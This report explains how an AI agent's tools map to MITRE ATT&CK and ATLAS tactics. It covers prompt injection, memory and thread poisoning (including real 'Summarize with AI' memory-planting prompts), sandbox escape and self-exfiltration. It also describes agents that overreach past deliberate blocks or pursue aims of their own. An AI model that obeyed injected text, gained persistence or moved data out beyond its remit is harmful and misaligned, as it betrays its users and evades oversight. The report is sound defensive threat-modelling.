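# AI Agent Tools and the Tactics of Persistence, Privilege Escalation and Exfiltration

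## Agents, their tools and the language of intrusions

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with ordinary software. The model outputs a request for an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to generate its next request. Each action the model may request is a tool, such as a function that sends an email, runs a program or saves a note. Businesses connect agents to mailboxes, databases and cloud accounts, so an agent often starts with access that an outside attacker would have to break in to get.

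Security teams describe intrusions with shared catalogues, chiefly ATT&CK, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains, and ATLAS, a companion catalogue for attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) explains that MITRE created ATLAS because traditional security models miss some of the attack paths that AI opens. Applied to agents, the catalogues help identify which tools would let an agent keep its influence after a session ends, act later, change its own surroundings, gain wider authority or copy itself elsewhere. They also help in assessing how much of this today's permission rules prevent.

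### One tool call from start to finish

When a user asks an office agent to email the March sales figures to a colleague in accounts, the application, which is the program a developer has written around the model, passes the request to the model with a list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, description and schema, a formal statement of the inputs it takes. The model receives these definitions as text. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, they go into the system message, the standing text that comes before anything the user writes.

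The model outputs a structured request containing the name of the email tool, a recipient and a message body. The email has not been sent yet. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

The application now reads the request, and this is the natural place for a check. The software can compare the recipient with an approved list, ask a person to confirm, or refuse, but it doesn't have to do any of these. Anthropic supplies a ready-made component that runs whatever tools the model calls. *Tool runner (SDK)* directs developers who want human approval or conditional execution to a manual loop instead, where they have to add the check themselves.

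If the request passes, the application sends the email and gets back a result, such as a confirmation or an error. It then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's tool call and the result. The model either writes its final answer or calls another tool, and the cycle repeats for as many rounds as the task takes.

Anthropic can run web search, web page retrieval and code execution on its own servers. A single request may then trigger several searches or program runs before the application receives anything. The developer still decides whether to enable these tools, but usually sees the individual calls only after they have run.

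Tool results also matter for security because they join the same conversation that holds the user's instructions. When an agent opens a web page or an incoming email, a stranger's words enter its input. This makes prompt injection possible, in which text in an agent's input makes it follow someone else's instructions. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line addressed to the agent instead of its user. The attacker only needs a way to place text where the agent will read it, not a password or access to the model. Applications label tool results as such, but the model still has to determine which instructions to follow, and it can get this wrong.

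### What a tool affords

The model receives a tool's schema and its results but never sees the code behind them. Similarly, people who review an agent often have only a list of tool names, which reveals little about what the tools can do.

A tool affordance is what a tool makes possible in a given deployment, whether or not anyone intended it. The word "affordance" comes from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for what an environment offers an animal. The definition includes the deployment because an email tool, for example, can reach different people depending on how it is set up. In a sample email function in OpenAI's guide, the model fills in both the recipient and the text, so an agent with that function could email any address. The same guide advises developers not to make the model supply values already available to the code. In its example, the application passes the order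 number to a refund function, so the model doesn't have to. A developer who treats email the same way fixes the address in code and lets the model write only the body. OpenAI gives this advice to reduce the model's work, but it also improves security considerably in this case, because the tool can then reach only one mailbox.

If the agent can also read a customer list, it could use the unrestricted tool to send the list to a stranger, because someone tricked it or because it picked the wrong contact. The tool with the fixed address can send the list only to one mailbox, and whether that is safe depends on who or what reads the mailbox. If a ticketing system automatically acts on messages sent there, the restricted tool also lets the agent start work in another system, which the tool's designer may never have considered. An agent that can read nothing confidential has little to leak, even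 through the unrestricted tool.

Anthropic publishes standard definitions for general-purpose tools that keep notes, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), edit files, or control a desktop or browser. The definition of a shell tool includes almost no information about the tool's limits, which depend on the account that runs the commands and on the sandbox, if there is one. A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. The same shell tool can therefore expose two companies to very different risks.

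### How ATT&CK came about and how it is built

In Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital*, project leader Adam Pennington recalls that ATT&CK grew out of exercises held in 2013 at a MITRE site in Fort Meade, Maryland. Staff put sensors on desktop computers and studied how a red team attacked and a blue team defended. Observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real intruders, but they had no common language for explaining what it should change. They therefore turned to data from real attacks, and the exercise ended with a basic spreadsheet.

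The catalogue served a research project named FMX, which had used a live part of MITRE's corporate network as a laboratory since 2010. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018), in *MITRE ATT&CK*, describe the project's approach as "assume breach", meaning that the researchers assumed an intruder was already inside and tried to get better at detecting intrusions. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics and mainly covered Windows. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, the current version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 44 mitigations for enterprise systems alone.

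A tactic is the adversary's aim at one stage of an intrusion, and a technique is a way of achieving that aim. Persistence is a tactic, and Scheduled Task/Job is one of the techniques under it. Many techniques have sub-techniques, and the level below those is procedures, the exact steps that particular groups have taken. A defender who wants to know what a tool could be used for can mostly stop at the level of techniques.

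Mitigations are vendor-neutral classes of defence. One is Application Isolation and Sandboxing, which MITRE's *Enterprise Mitigations* describes as restricting the execution of code to a virtual environment. MITRE links each mitigation to the individual techniques it may prevent, and records in a technique's entry when it knows of no mitigation. It does not link mitigations to whole tactics such as persistence, so anyone who wants to know how well a defence deals with a tactic has to check the techniques under it.

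The tactics do not form a sequence. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* contrasts them on this point with Lockheed Martin's older Cyber Kill Chain, which sets out an attack in ordered phases. An intrusion may skip some tactics, and an agent could likewise gain lasting influence without gaining extra permissions. The list of tactics also changes, so a mapping of tools to tactics needs a version number. MITRE added Impact, which covers disruption and destruction, in 2019, and MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record the division of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment.

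### Persistence, privilege escalation and exfiltration

Three of the fifteen tactics matter most for agents. MITRE defines persistence as techniques adversaries use to "keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials, and other interruptions". An intruder who loses access when someone reboots the machine or changes a password has not persisted. For an agent, the usual interruption is the end of a session, and anything that survives it must be stored somewhere in the agent's environment. What survives may be influence over later sessions rather than access in the strict sense, so for agents it makes sense to count both as persistence.

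MITRE describes privilege escalation as techniques to "gain higher-level permissions on a system or network". MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) applies the same definition to AI systems, with examples that range from full control of a machine to a user account with permission to perform one specific function. By that standard, an agent that can only read a calendar escalates its privileges if it finds a way to edit it. MITRE also notes that escalation techniques often overlap with persistence techniques, because operating system features that let an intruder stay can also run with higher permissions.

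MITRE defines exfiltration as techniques to "steal data from your network". The ATLAS version includes AI artifacts among the things an adversary may take. The extreme case is self-exfiltration, in which an AI system moves its own weights (the numbers, set in training, that make up the model) outside its developer's control. The word "steal" implies a motive, but an agent can also send data out by accident, for example by attaching the wrong file to an email. For agents, it is more useful to define exfiltration as any movement of data out of the system that should hold it, whatever the motive.

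The first version of ATT&CK treated data gathering as part of exfiltration. MITRE later made Collection a separate tactic because the two steps can happen at different times and defenders can detect them in different places. The separation is often obvious with agents, because one tool reads a customer list and another sends the email.

### Three reasons an agent may act like an intruder

Strom and colleagues write that ATT&CK deals with how "external adversaries compromise and operate within computer information networks". An agent is already inside the network, with access that its operator gave it, but it may still take the same actions as an intruder.

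An outsider may have hijacked the agent, typically through prompt injection. That outsider is then an adversary in the ordinary sense, and the agent is the instrument.

An agent can also overreach without anyone having tampered with it. While working on the task it was given, it goes beyond what its operator would have allowed, for instance by getting around a deliberate block. Schuett (2026), in *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, compares agents to untrustworthy employees more than to burglars, because they can use legitimate credentials and improvise. OpenAI's accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, prompted the article.

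The remaining possibility is that the agent pursues aims its operator did not set. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training but cannot directly set its goals, so a model could acquire goals that nobody chose and act on them when it has the means. The likelihood of this is far more disputed than that of hijacking or overreach.

The three can look identical from the outside. Suppose an agent creates an access key that will keep working after its task is finished. It may have been following an instruction in a web page, it may have needed a new key because its old one kept expiring halfway through the job, or it may be securing access for purposes of its own. The log shows a new key in each case. Analysts of human intrusions face the same problem, because several groups use the same techniques, and Strom and colleagues recommend against identifying an attacker from techniques alone.

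Tools can be mapped to tactics without knowing why an agent acted. Although a tactic is the "why" of an action, MITRE treats tactics as tags and assigns them to a technique according to the results it can achieve. A technique that can secure lasting access belongs under persistence whoever uses it, and a tool that makes the technique available can be mapped before anything has happened. Strom and colleagues describe the whole approach as a move from asking what did happen to asking what could happen.

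A map of this kind will include a lot of ordinary work. Creating access keys is routine, and so is logging in with a valid account, which ATT&CK also lists as a technique. Strom and colleagues point out that logins happen in any environment and that only context can show whether one is malicious. An entry on the map marks only possible misuse, so the defender still has to decide whether to restrict the action, log it or do nothing. Some restrictions work whatever the cause of the misuse. Fixing an email tool's recipient limits where the tool can send data whether the agent is hijacked, careless or scheming, while training a model to disregard injected text helps only against hijacking.

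*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) separates a threat, which is anything that might cause damage, from a risk, which combines the chance that the threat succeeds with the severity of the result. The map covers only threats. To estimate the risk from hijacking, one would need to know how often hostile text reaches the agent and how often the model obeys it. For overreach, one would need to know how often tasks run into obstacles and what the model does when they do. For aims of the agent's own, one would need to know whether the model has any and what circumstances would bring them out. A list of tools doesn't provide this information, and the answers may change with each new model. An ATT&CK entry is good evidence that a technique works but poor evidence of how often anyone uses it, because ATT&CK draws largely on public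 reports and most incidents never become public.

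## How a tool is matched to a tactic

ATLAS is the easiest place to start mapping agent tools to tactics because it has entries written specifically for agents. MITRE publishes it as a website and as a machine-readable data file. The file is the better source for mapping because it explicitly lists every link between a technique and a tactic.

### What the ATLAS file contains

MITRE lists 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques in release 2026.07 of ATLAS. Fourteen of the tactics, including persistence, privilege escalation and exfiltration, have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS and cover steps specific to attacks on AI, such as gaining the ability to query a model and preparing an attack on it. ATLAS still has a single Defense Evasion tactic, which MITRE has divided in ATT&CK.

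In the file, an "achieves" link runs from a technique to a tactic it can serve, a "mitigates" link from a defensive measure to a technique it may reduce, and a "specializes" link from a sub-technique to its parent. The file has no entries for particular tools such as calendars or email, so anyone mapping a tool to a tactic has to supply the link from tool to technique and can take only the link from technique to tactic from MITRE.

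MITRE also labels each technique with the kinds of system it concerns: Predictive AI, Generative AI, Agentic AI or Enterprise. Filtering for Agentic AI alone would leave out techniques that matter for agents. Command and Scripting Interpreter, the natural match for a tool that runs code, has only the Enterprise label. Escape to Host, which concerns breaking out of a sandbox, also has only that label.

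A further label, maturity, grades the evidence. MITRE introduced it in September 2025 with three values:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- *Realized*: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The current file lists sending data out through an agent's tools as "realized" and manipulating an agent's memory as "demonstrated". It lists AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, in which someone plants misleading content in a source the agent consults, as only "feasible".

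MITRE rates the maturity of prompt injection as a whole as "realized", but rates the indirect form, where the hostile text comes from a source such as a web page or database, as "demonstrated". It rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing as only "feasible", although the entry cites reports of large frauds against real companies. This may be because a technique counts as realized only if it was used in an incident aimed at an AI-enabled system, and these frauds were aimed at people. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new filter on the ATLAS website that lets defenders prioritize techniques by maturity. A map of what tools make possible should include entries at every level and show each one's label, since filtering for "realized" would remove memory manipulation entirely.

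### How agents entered the catalogue

When MITRE (2021) launched the ATLAS website in June 2021, the catalogue had 30 techniques, several of them imported from ATT&CK. It dealt mainly with attacks on machine learning models. In its current definition of persistence, MITRE still gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as examples of what an intruder typically leaves behind.

An early entry about tools, originally called LLM Plugin Compromise, dates from October 2023, when chatbots were starting to use plugins, which connected them to other services. MITRE renamed the entry AI Agent Tool Invocation in September 2025, in the release that introduced agents as a separate subject.

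Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on that release. Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques, which the two organisations adapted from Zenity's open-source matrix of attacks on agents. The current file links four of them to persistence, four to discovery (finding out what an agent can reach and what triggers it), three to collection, two to credential theft and one to exfiltration. It links none to privilege escalation.

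Later ATLAS releases added an entry for destroying data through an agent's tools in November 2025, Escape to Host in January 2026, and AI Agent Tool Poisoning, in which the tool itself is malicious, in March 2026. ATLAS grew from 66 to 101 techniques in ten months. ATT&CK's enterprise catalogue is more than twice as large but is growing more slowly. MITRE counted 222 techniques there in April 2026 and only five more in October. A mapping based on ATLAS therefore goes out of date sooner, especially now that, as Cunningham and Dotter report, ATLAS has monthly releases.

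The current ATLAS file has tactics for lateral movement (spreading from one system to another) and command and control (communicating with compromised systems to direct them), but some commentary gives the impression that it has neither. Posture Check's *MITRE ATLAS for AI Defenders*, for example, lists 14 "top tactics" and omits both. The list seems to be based on an older version of ATLAS. MITRE created the entry for Command and Control in April 2024 and the one for Lateral Movement in October 2025, and the list fits the catalogue as it stood shortly before the earlier date, including old names such as ML Model Access. The omission matters here because MITRE singles out agents as valuable targets for lateral movement, on the grounds that they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

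### From tool to tactic in four steps

Matching tools to tactics begins with a list of everything the agent can call, including tools that run on the model provider's servers. Each tool is listed as deployed, with the account it uses and any limits the developer has fixed in code. The list should also include anything the tools can trigger. In its entry on AI Agent Tool Invocation, MITRE notes that an agent may cause an installed application to open or act even if the agent was never given that application as a tool.

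For each tool, the analyst then writes down what it can change and how long the change lasts. Reading a calendar changes nothing, but it brings new text into the session. The result of a calculation in a disposable sandbox disappears with the sandbox. Sending an email is permanent, while a saved note lasts until someone deletes it. Recording the duration makes candidates for persistence easy to find, because they are the changes that outlast the session. It also helps to record who or what will read the change later, because a note can influence a later session only if that session loads it.

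After writing down the change, the analyst looks for techniques whose descriptions fit it. The name of a tool is a poor guide. For example, MITRE includes updating customer records among the variants of exfiltration through tools, although a function for doing so sounds like data entry. Data can leave in any record that an outsider can read. If ATLAS has nothing suitable, the analyst turns to ATT&CK, whose tactics and techniques MITRE describes as complementary to those in ATLAS. If neither catalogue has a match, the tool stays on the list with a blank beside it. It may still be dangerous even though nobody has catalogued such a technique.

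After choosing a technique, the analyst finds its tactics by following its "achieves" links. The analyst copies all of them, along with the release number and the maturity label, and notes which ones the deployment allows. Copying the links takes no judgement, so if two people map the same agent using the same release and get different tactics, they probably described a change differently or chose different techniques. Their notes should show where they differed.

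In the experience of Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. This is a practical reason to match tools to tactics. A catalogue can also become a checkbox exercise if people fill in the tactics but don't describe what each tool changes.

### One technique, several tactics

Only eight of the 101 ATLAS techniques are linked to more than one tactic. AI Agent Tool Invocation is one of them, and is linked to execution, privilege escalation and lateral movement. The description in MITRE's file suggests why. Calling a tool makes software run, which is execution. Some agents have tools that their users can't reach directly, so a person who gets the agent to use one gains permissions they did not have. And because tools connect the agent to other applications and services, an intruder can use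 a call to move from one system to another.

This entry fits practically every tool an agent could have, so listing all three tactics beside each one would make every tool look equally dangerous. It makes more sense to apply the entry once to the whole deployment and check its conditions tool by tool. Execution always applies. Privilege escalation applies where a tool can do something that the person giving the instructions could not do alone, and lateral movement applies where a tool reaches into another system.

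Many techniques can also lead to the same tactic. ATLAS lists nine techniques under persistence, six under exfiltration and four under privilege escalation. These counts are a poor guide to which tactic is more likely or more harmful, because one of the four under privilege escalation, AI Agent Tool Invocation, covers a vast range of tools.

A single tool can match several techniques too. An email tool can send confidential data to a stranger, which is exfiltration. It can also send a deceptive message to a colleague, which is phishing, a technique ATLAS lists under both initial access and lateral movement. If a company only lets the tool send email to one internal mailbox, it prevents most of the exfiltration, but a deceptive message could still reach whoever reads that mailbox.

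### An office assistant, tool by tool

An example assistant can read a calendar, send email, save memories, schedule tasks and run code. The table gives the closest technique for each tool, before any special features of the deployment are considered.

| Tool | What it can change, and for how long | Closest technique | Tactic | Maturity in ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a calendar | Nothing in the calendar; the entries join the session's input | Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools | Collection | Demonstrated |
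| Send email | A message leaves, and nobody can count on getting it back | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Exfiltration | Realized |
| Save memories | Notes that later sessions load, until someone deletes them | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Persistence | Demonstrated |
| Schedule tasks | Future runs, until they finish or someone cancels them | Scheduled Task/Job (ATT&CK) | Persistence | No scheduling technique under persistence |
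| Run code | Whatever the account and the sandbox allow | Command and Scripting Interpreter | Execution | Demonstrated |

The calendar tool only reads, but it is a possible route for indirect prompt injection, which ATLAS lists under execution. In most offices anyone can send an invitation, and its text may then enter the assistant's input. Whether the tool also matches privilege escalation depends on whose permissions it uses. If the assistant reads calendars through a central account that can see everyone's appointments, a junior employee could ask about the director's week and get an answer. That is privilege escalation by MITRE's broad definition, even though nobody has broken into anything. If the tool uses the employee's own permissions instead, it is not matched to privilege escalation.

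None of the nine persistence techniques in ATLAS covers tasks set to run later, so the match for a scheduling tool has to come from ATT&CK. The match is approximate, because the ATT&CK technique concerns operating system schedulers, while an assistant's scheduler may belong to the application around the model. The aim and effect are similar enough to justify the match, but a defence against misuse of one kind of scheduler may not work for the other.

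Running code is the hardest tool to match to a tactic. Its direct match is execution, but MITRE observes that techniques for running malicious code are "often paired with techniques from all other tactics". The sandbox determines which other tactics belong in the row. Exfiltration belongs there if the sandbox has a network connection, because code can then send data out, and persistence belongs there if files survive the end of the session. If the sandbox has no network connection and the company deletes it after each run, the row stays close to plain execution, provided that code can't escape the sandbox and nothing else acts on the results.

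Two of the five tools lead directly to persistence, and one leads directly to exfiltration. Privilege escalation depends on the accounts behind the tools, so it can't be identified from the tools' names. A reviewer who saw only the names would probably pick out code and email as the risky tools. The mapping adds memory and scheduling, which sound like conveniences.

The method can be tested by changing the deployment and checking whether the mapping changes too. If the mapping stays the same, it is based only on tool names. Suppose the company makes memories expire at the end of each session. The memory tool then no longer leads to persistence, even though its name and schema are unchanged. If the company also limits email to one internal mailbox, email can exfiltrate only what can leave through that mailbox. The row for code still needs checking, because an open network connection would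 provide another way to send data out.

### The agent as instrument and as adversary

In ATLAS, an agent is something an adversary attacks or uses. In the entry on tool invocation, for example, adversaries "use their access to an AI agent". This works well for hijacking, but to cover an agent that overreaches or pursues its own aims, the analyst has to treat the agent as the adversary and check whether the technique still makes sense.

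Techniques that describe an effect, such as destroying data or sending it to the wrong place, usually apply to an agent acting on its own account. Most techniques that describe how an outsider gains control do not apply, because they require an outsider's input. Prompt injection needs someone else's text, and so does the usual form of jailbreaking, in which a person's prompts get a model to ignore its safety training. LLM Jailbreak, one of the four ATLAS techniques for privilege escalation, therefore has little relevance to such an agent. Tool invocation, Escape to Host and Valid Accounts (the use of legitimate logins) still apply.

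A mapping can also give less weight to reconnaissance and initial access, and more to the tactics that follow, because an agent starts out with a login and a set of tools.

MITRE comes closest to treating the agent as an actor in Deploy AI Agent, an entry about intruders who start their own agent inside a victim's network. The agent may work out for itself how to reach the intruder's goals, and MITRE notes that this also means a loss of control for the intruder. A company that deploys an office assistant is in a similar position, but ATLAS has no entry written from the company's point of view. According to The Stack, Google DeepMind's 2026 taxonomy TRAIT&R extends the ATT&CK approach to cases where the AI agent is the adversary.

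### Do past attacks say anything about agents?

ATT&CK records what human intruders have done, and an agent may act differently. Zenity argues that traditional threat models assumed workflows that people start and applications that stay the same, and do not fully account for agents that call tools and operate continuously across systems. Zenity has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the point is sound, because an agent has different strengths from a human intruder and no reason to share the habits people pick up from one another.

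Some people who study intrusions take the opposite view. A talk listed in MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, the programme of a conference on the catalogue, argues from operational data and historical examples that "the past is indeed a good predictor of the future". It argues that new technology and a fascination with novelty create an illusion of change, while the technical details of startling breaches often reveal well-worn techniques. This is good evidence about human adversaries, and it applies reasonably well to hijacked agents because a human still sets the aim. It is much weaker evidence about an agent without a human adversary.

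The catalogues, especially ATLAS, are also less tied to the past than the objection implies. MITRE bases ATLAS on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups as well as on observed attacks, so it can include a technique before any criminal has used it. ATT&CK moves more slowly. In October 2026 MITRE added to it techniques that target or use AI, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, but defenders who had waited for that entry would have been too late to prevent the breach.

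The objection applies more to techniques than to tactics. An agent might not use the same methods as a human intruder, and today's lists might not include the method it would use. The aims are more stable because they follow from how computers work. Influence that outlasts a session has to be stored somewhere, and data that leaves a system has to pass through some channel. An analyst can therefore look for anything in the deployment that stores or transmits information and check which tools can reach it, even where no catalogued technique fits.

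### From possible to probable

A match shows only that misuse is possible, and even the label "realized" may rest on a single incident. Security teams face a related problem when they use ATT&CK to chart which techniques their alarms can detect. A case study of 144 detection rules, summarised in MITRE's *Blog Posts*, found that such mappings alone do not reveal the depth or quality of the detection. Similarly, in a chart of tools, an entry under exfiltration looks the same whether the tool can reach one mailbox or the whole internet, so each entry has to keep its notes on what the tool can change.

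Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, show how much it takes to get from possibilities to probabilities. They built models of nine kinds of attack by people who use AI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. In each model, the expected harm in a year depends on four quantities:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

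The probability that an attack succeeds is estimated by dividing it into ATT&CK tactics and assuming that the attacker must succeed at every one included. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities for each tactic, provided that each is conditional on success at the others. With four tactics at 80 percent each, for example, the attack succeeds about 41 percent of the time. If a defence halves the probability for any one tactic, the overall probability also halves, to about 20 percent.

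This arithmetic explains the interest in chokepoints, the techniques that adversaries rely on. A defence at a chokepoint can weaken an attack without addressing the other steps. When MITRE (2026) investigated OpenClaw, an open-source agent, it mapped patterns of behaviour to ATLAS and looked for chokepoints.

Removing a tool works less well where there are other ways to achieve the same tactic. Murray and colleagues treat some techniques as alternatives, any one of which is enough, and an attacker may be able to try them all. As an invented example, suppose the office assistant's memory and its scheduler each offered an independent 50 percent chance of persistence, for a combined chance of 75 percent. Removing the memory tool would lower this to 50 percent, a much smaller gain than someone looking at that tool alone might expect. A mapping should therefore group tools by tactic before anyone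 decides which to restrict.

Murray and colleagues considered a far more detailed approach, using attack trees that set out the possible steps through a particular network. They rejected this because no single network represents a whole class of targets, data about specific networks are sparse, and experts would have had to supply an impractical number of estimates. A model with that many parameters also risks overfitting, meaning it fits the quirks of a few cases and predicts new ones badly. They break a tactic down into techniques only where the detail is essential and the evidence supports it. For the most capable attackers, whose methods are often unknown or highly varied, they prefer to model only tactics.

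The same caution applies to agents, whose behaviour is at least as hard to predict. It is reasonable to match a tool to techniques first and then state the result as a tactic, because a statement such as "This assistant can keep influence after a session ends" is likely to remain true when MITRE renames or divides the technique behind it. The record should still include the technique, because MITRE attaches defensive measures to techniques.

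Working with tactics has its own drawbacks. Because a tactic may recur within an attack, Murray and colleagues ask experts for one joint probability covering every use of it. They allow only success or failure as outcomes, so they can't represent the theft of half the data as a partial success. They also leave out tactics that help an attacker but aren't necessary. With agents, persistence will often be one of these. An assistant that emails a customer list to a stranger within a single session does harm without persisting, although a lasting foothold would let it send next month's list too.

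The estimates are tentative. Nine cybersecurity experts gave figures for one of the nine scenarios, while language models playing experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Their baselines also draw on years of records of human crime, and no comparable record exists for an agent that pursues its own aims.

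## Memory and scheduled tasks: how an agent's influence outlasts a session

The office assistant has two direct routes to persistence: memory and scheduling. A saved memory has no effect until someone opens another session and the application loads it, but a scheduled task opens the session itself, so it keeps working even if nobody uses the assistant for a month.

### What an agent remembers

A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations by itself. Its weights normally stay the same between sessions, so any details about a particular user have to be in the text it receives. A memory feature saves text outside the model and adds it to the input of later sessions.

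In a February report on attempts to manipulate this feature, Microsoft (2026) lists what assistants typically save: preferences such as a favourite format, context such as key contacts and past projects, and explicit instructions such as a rule to cite sources in every summary. MITRE's list for agents also includes conversation summaries, stored chat history and an agent's records of its own experience. Saved instructions are the obvious security concern, but false facts can also do harm. If the office assistant has saved the wrong address for the accounts department, it may send the March figures to that address without any hostile instruction.

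Text enters an assistant's memory when the user asks it to remember something, or when the model calls the memory tool to save a detail that looks useful. Some applications also review a conversation afterwards and save what seems worth keeping. In its June guidance on protecting memory, Microsoft (2026) points out that memory events usually happen apart from the user's interactions, which disrupts the usual human-in-the-loop controls. A user who would notice a strange email in the outbox may never see a new entry in the assistant's memory.

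Applications also differ in when they read memories back. Some load every entry at the start of a session, while others search the store and load only the entries that seem relevant to the current request. In an application that searches, an entry about suppliers can go unused for months until someone asks about them. A tester who opened a new session and asked about something else would miss it.

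Saving outside text to memory can make it look like the user's own preference. For example, a supplier's email might contain a line asking the assistant to recommend that supplier. When the assistant reads the email, the application labels the line as part of a tool result, which gives the model some reason to ignore it. If the model saves the line anyway, next month's session may load it alongside the user's real preferences, with no sign that it came from outside. Microsoft's February report describes the assistant treating such a planted entry as a legitimate preference. The attacker has to fool the model only once and doesn't need to be involved when the user later asks which supplier to choose.

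Memory can also give an agent unintended permissions without an attacker. A user in a hurry might tell the assistant to send one report without showing a draft first, and the assistant might save this as a general preference. Every later session would then start with a permission the user never meant to give. A filter for hostile text would miss this because the saved preference contains none.

Under Microsoft's June guidance, companies should protect an agent's memory like customer data because it holds valuable information about users. They should also govern it like any system that can act, because it shapes the agent's behaviour and drives tool calls. Encrypting the memory store and restricting who can read it help keep the data confidential, but neither measure keeps false entries out.

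### Context poisoning: memory and threads

MITRE added the technique AI Agent Context Poisoning to ATLAS in September 2025. An agent's context is all the text the model receives, and an adversary poisons it by adding material that changes the agent's later answers or actions. The technique has two sub-techniques, Memory and Thread.

An assistant's memory is the store it keeps for each user. Users control it by asking the assistant to remember things in ordinary conversation, and MITRE notes that an adversary can therefore add entries through prompt injection. A planted entry may be an instruction, or may only bias the assistant's answers in someone's favour.

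A thread is one continuing conversation, whose earlier messages go back to the model with each new request. Hostile text in a thread can affect everything that follows until the thread ends. That influence can persist across many sessions because people return to the same thread. MITRE also observes that models can take in ever longer conversations, so an old message stays in the input for longer.

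Threads can also have several users. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a Slack channel, where one member's message can influence how the agent behaves towards everyone else. A poisoned memory typically affects one user in every new conversation, while a poisoned channel affects many people, but only in that channel. Users can escape a poisoned thread's influence by starting a new one, but this doesn't remove a poisoned memory. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* lists both memory and Slack channel context among the data its business agents may use.

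In one ATLAS case study, a researcher got ChatGPT to save false facts from a shared document to its memory. The chat window showed that the memory had changed, but nobody had to confirm it. MITRE records persistence at two points. The false memories would affect all the user's future sessions, and the document remained available to other users, whose assistants might read it too. A full clean-up would therefore have meant dealing with the document as well as deleting the memories. MITRE adds that the spread makes it hard to trace where a memory came from.

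### The ATLAS label and the evidence from the wild

In the 2026.07 release of ATLAS, MITRE labels context poisoning and both its sub-techniques "demonstrated", the middle of its three maturity grades. Microsoft's February report is evidence that people outside laboratories were already trying memory poisoning.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found 50 distinct prompts that tried to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Many companies had put the links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened an assistant with a prompt already filled in, which asked it for a summary and to remember the company as, for instance, a trusted source. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy.

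All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the trend to publicly available tools that their makers advertised as a way to gain visibility in AI answers. The creator of one of them, CiteMET, objected to the suggestion of manipulation, saying that "remember" was never intended to be coercive (de Wet, 2026, *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*). But a reader who clicks a button for a summary has not asked the assistant to store a lasting preference, and may not know that it has.

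Microsoft matched this activity to the Memory sub-technique, under persistence. It also listed prompt injection and the user's click on a malicious link, both under execution. The technique therefore has a real-world report but is labeled below "realized", the grade for use by a threat actor in a real incident.

The label is defensible because the senders deliberately tried to change how other people's assistants would behave in future, and a criminal could use the same method with a more harmful message. But the senders were marketers, who don't fit the term "threat actor" well. Microsoft also counted attempts, and it doesn't report how many readers clicked or how many assistants saved the message. It says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviours that people had reported in its own Copilot.

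MITRE last modified the Memory entry on 27 May 2026, more than three months after Microsoft's report, and kept the label "demonstrated". A great many entries in the file have the same date, so the change probably reflects a general update rather than a decision made in light of the report. The label doesn't mean that nobody is trying this. Microsoft's sample came from email, so it would have missed companies whose links appeared only on websites. The report gives no basis for estimating what share of attempts succeed.

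### How to harden memory

MITRE's mitigation for poisoned memories is Memory Hardening, which controls how an application creates, changes, separates, checks and restores stored text. MITRE says that filters, which judge text while the agent is processing it, may help but cannot replace these controls. The controls fall into four groups.

With access control, the application authenticates each memory operation and restricts it to the right user, organisation, agent and session. This stops one employee's assistant from writing to another employee's memory. It does much less against the supplier's email, because the user's own assistant writes that memory and is authorised to do so.

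MITRE's security policy measures include limits on the size of a memory and the frequency of updates, integrity checks, and rules for retention and deletion. A size limit might have kept out the long marketing passages that Microsoft found, but not a one-line recommendation. If a retention rule deletes entries after 90 days, a planted preference lasts no longer than that unless someone plants it again or the assistant renews it, but the user also has to restate legitimate preferences.

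Tracking provenance most directly addresses the loss of labels. The application records where each update came from and keeps a history that includes known-good versions. If the line about the supplier is still labeled "from an incoming email", the application can refuse to treat it as a preference, or at least show the user its origin. The history also lets a defender quarantine a suspicious entry or restore an earlier version, but the defender needs to know when the poisoning began to choose the right one.

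Finally, auditing gives defenders a record of security-relevant reads and writes. MITRE recommends watching for unusually frequent updates and for repeated updates that the agent wrote on its own initiative. This is one of the few measures in ATLAS that apply when an agent acts without an outside adversary. Auditing would not prevent the mistaken note about drafts, but it could help someone find the note.

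MITRE links its Memory Hardening mitigation to context poisoning in general and to Memory, but not to Thread, even though the mitigation's description covers stored chat history. MITRE does link Thread to another mitigation, in which defenders stage controlled attacks on their own systems to check, among other things, that threads expire and can be reset. These tests can reveal a weakness, but the company still has to fix it.

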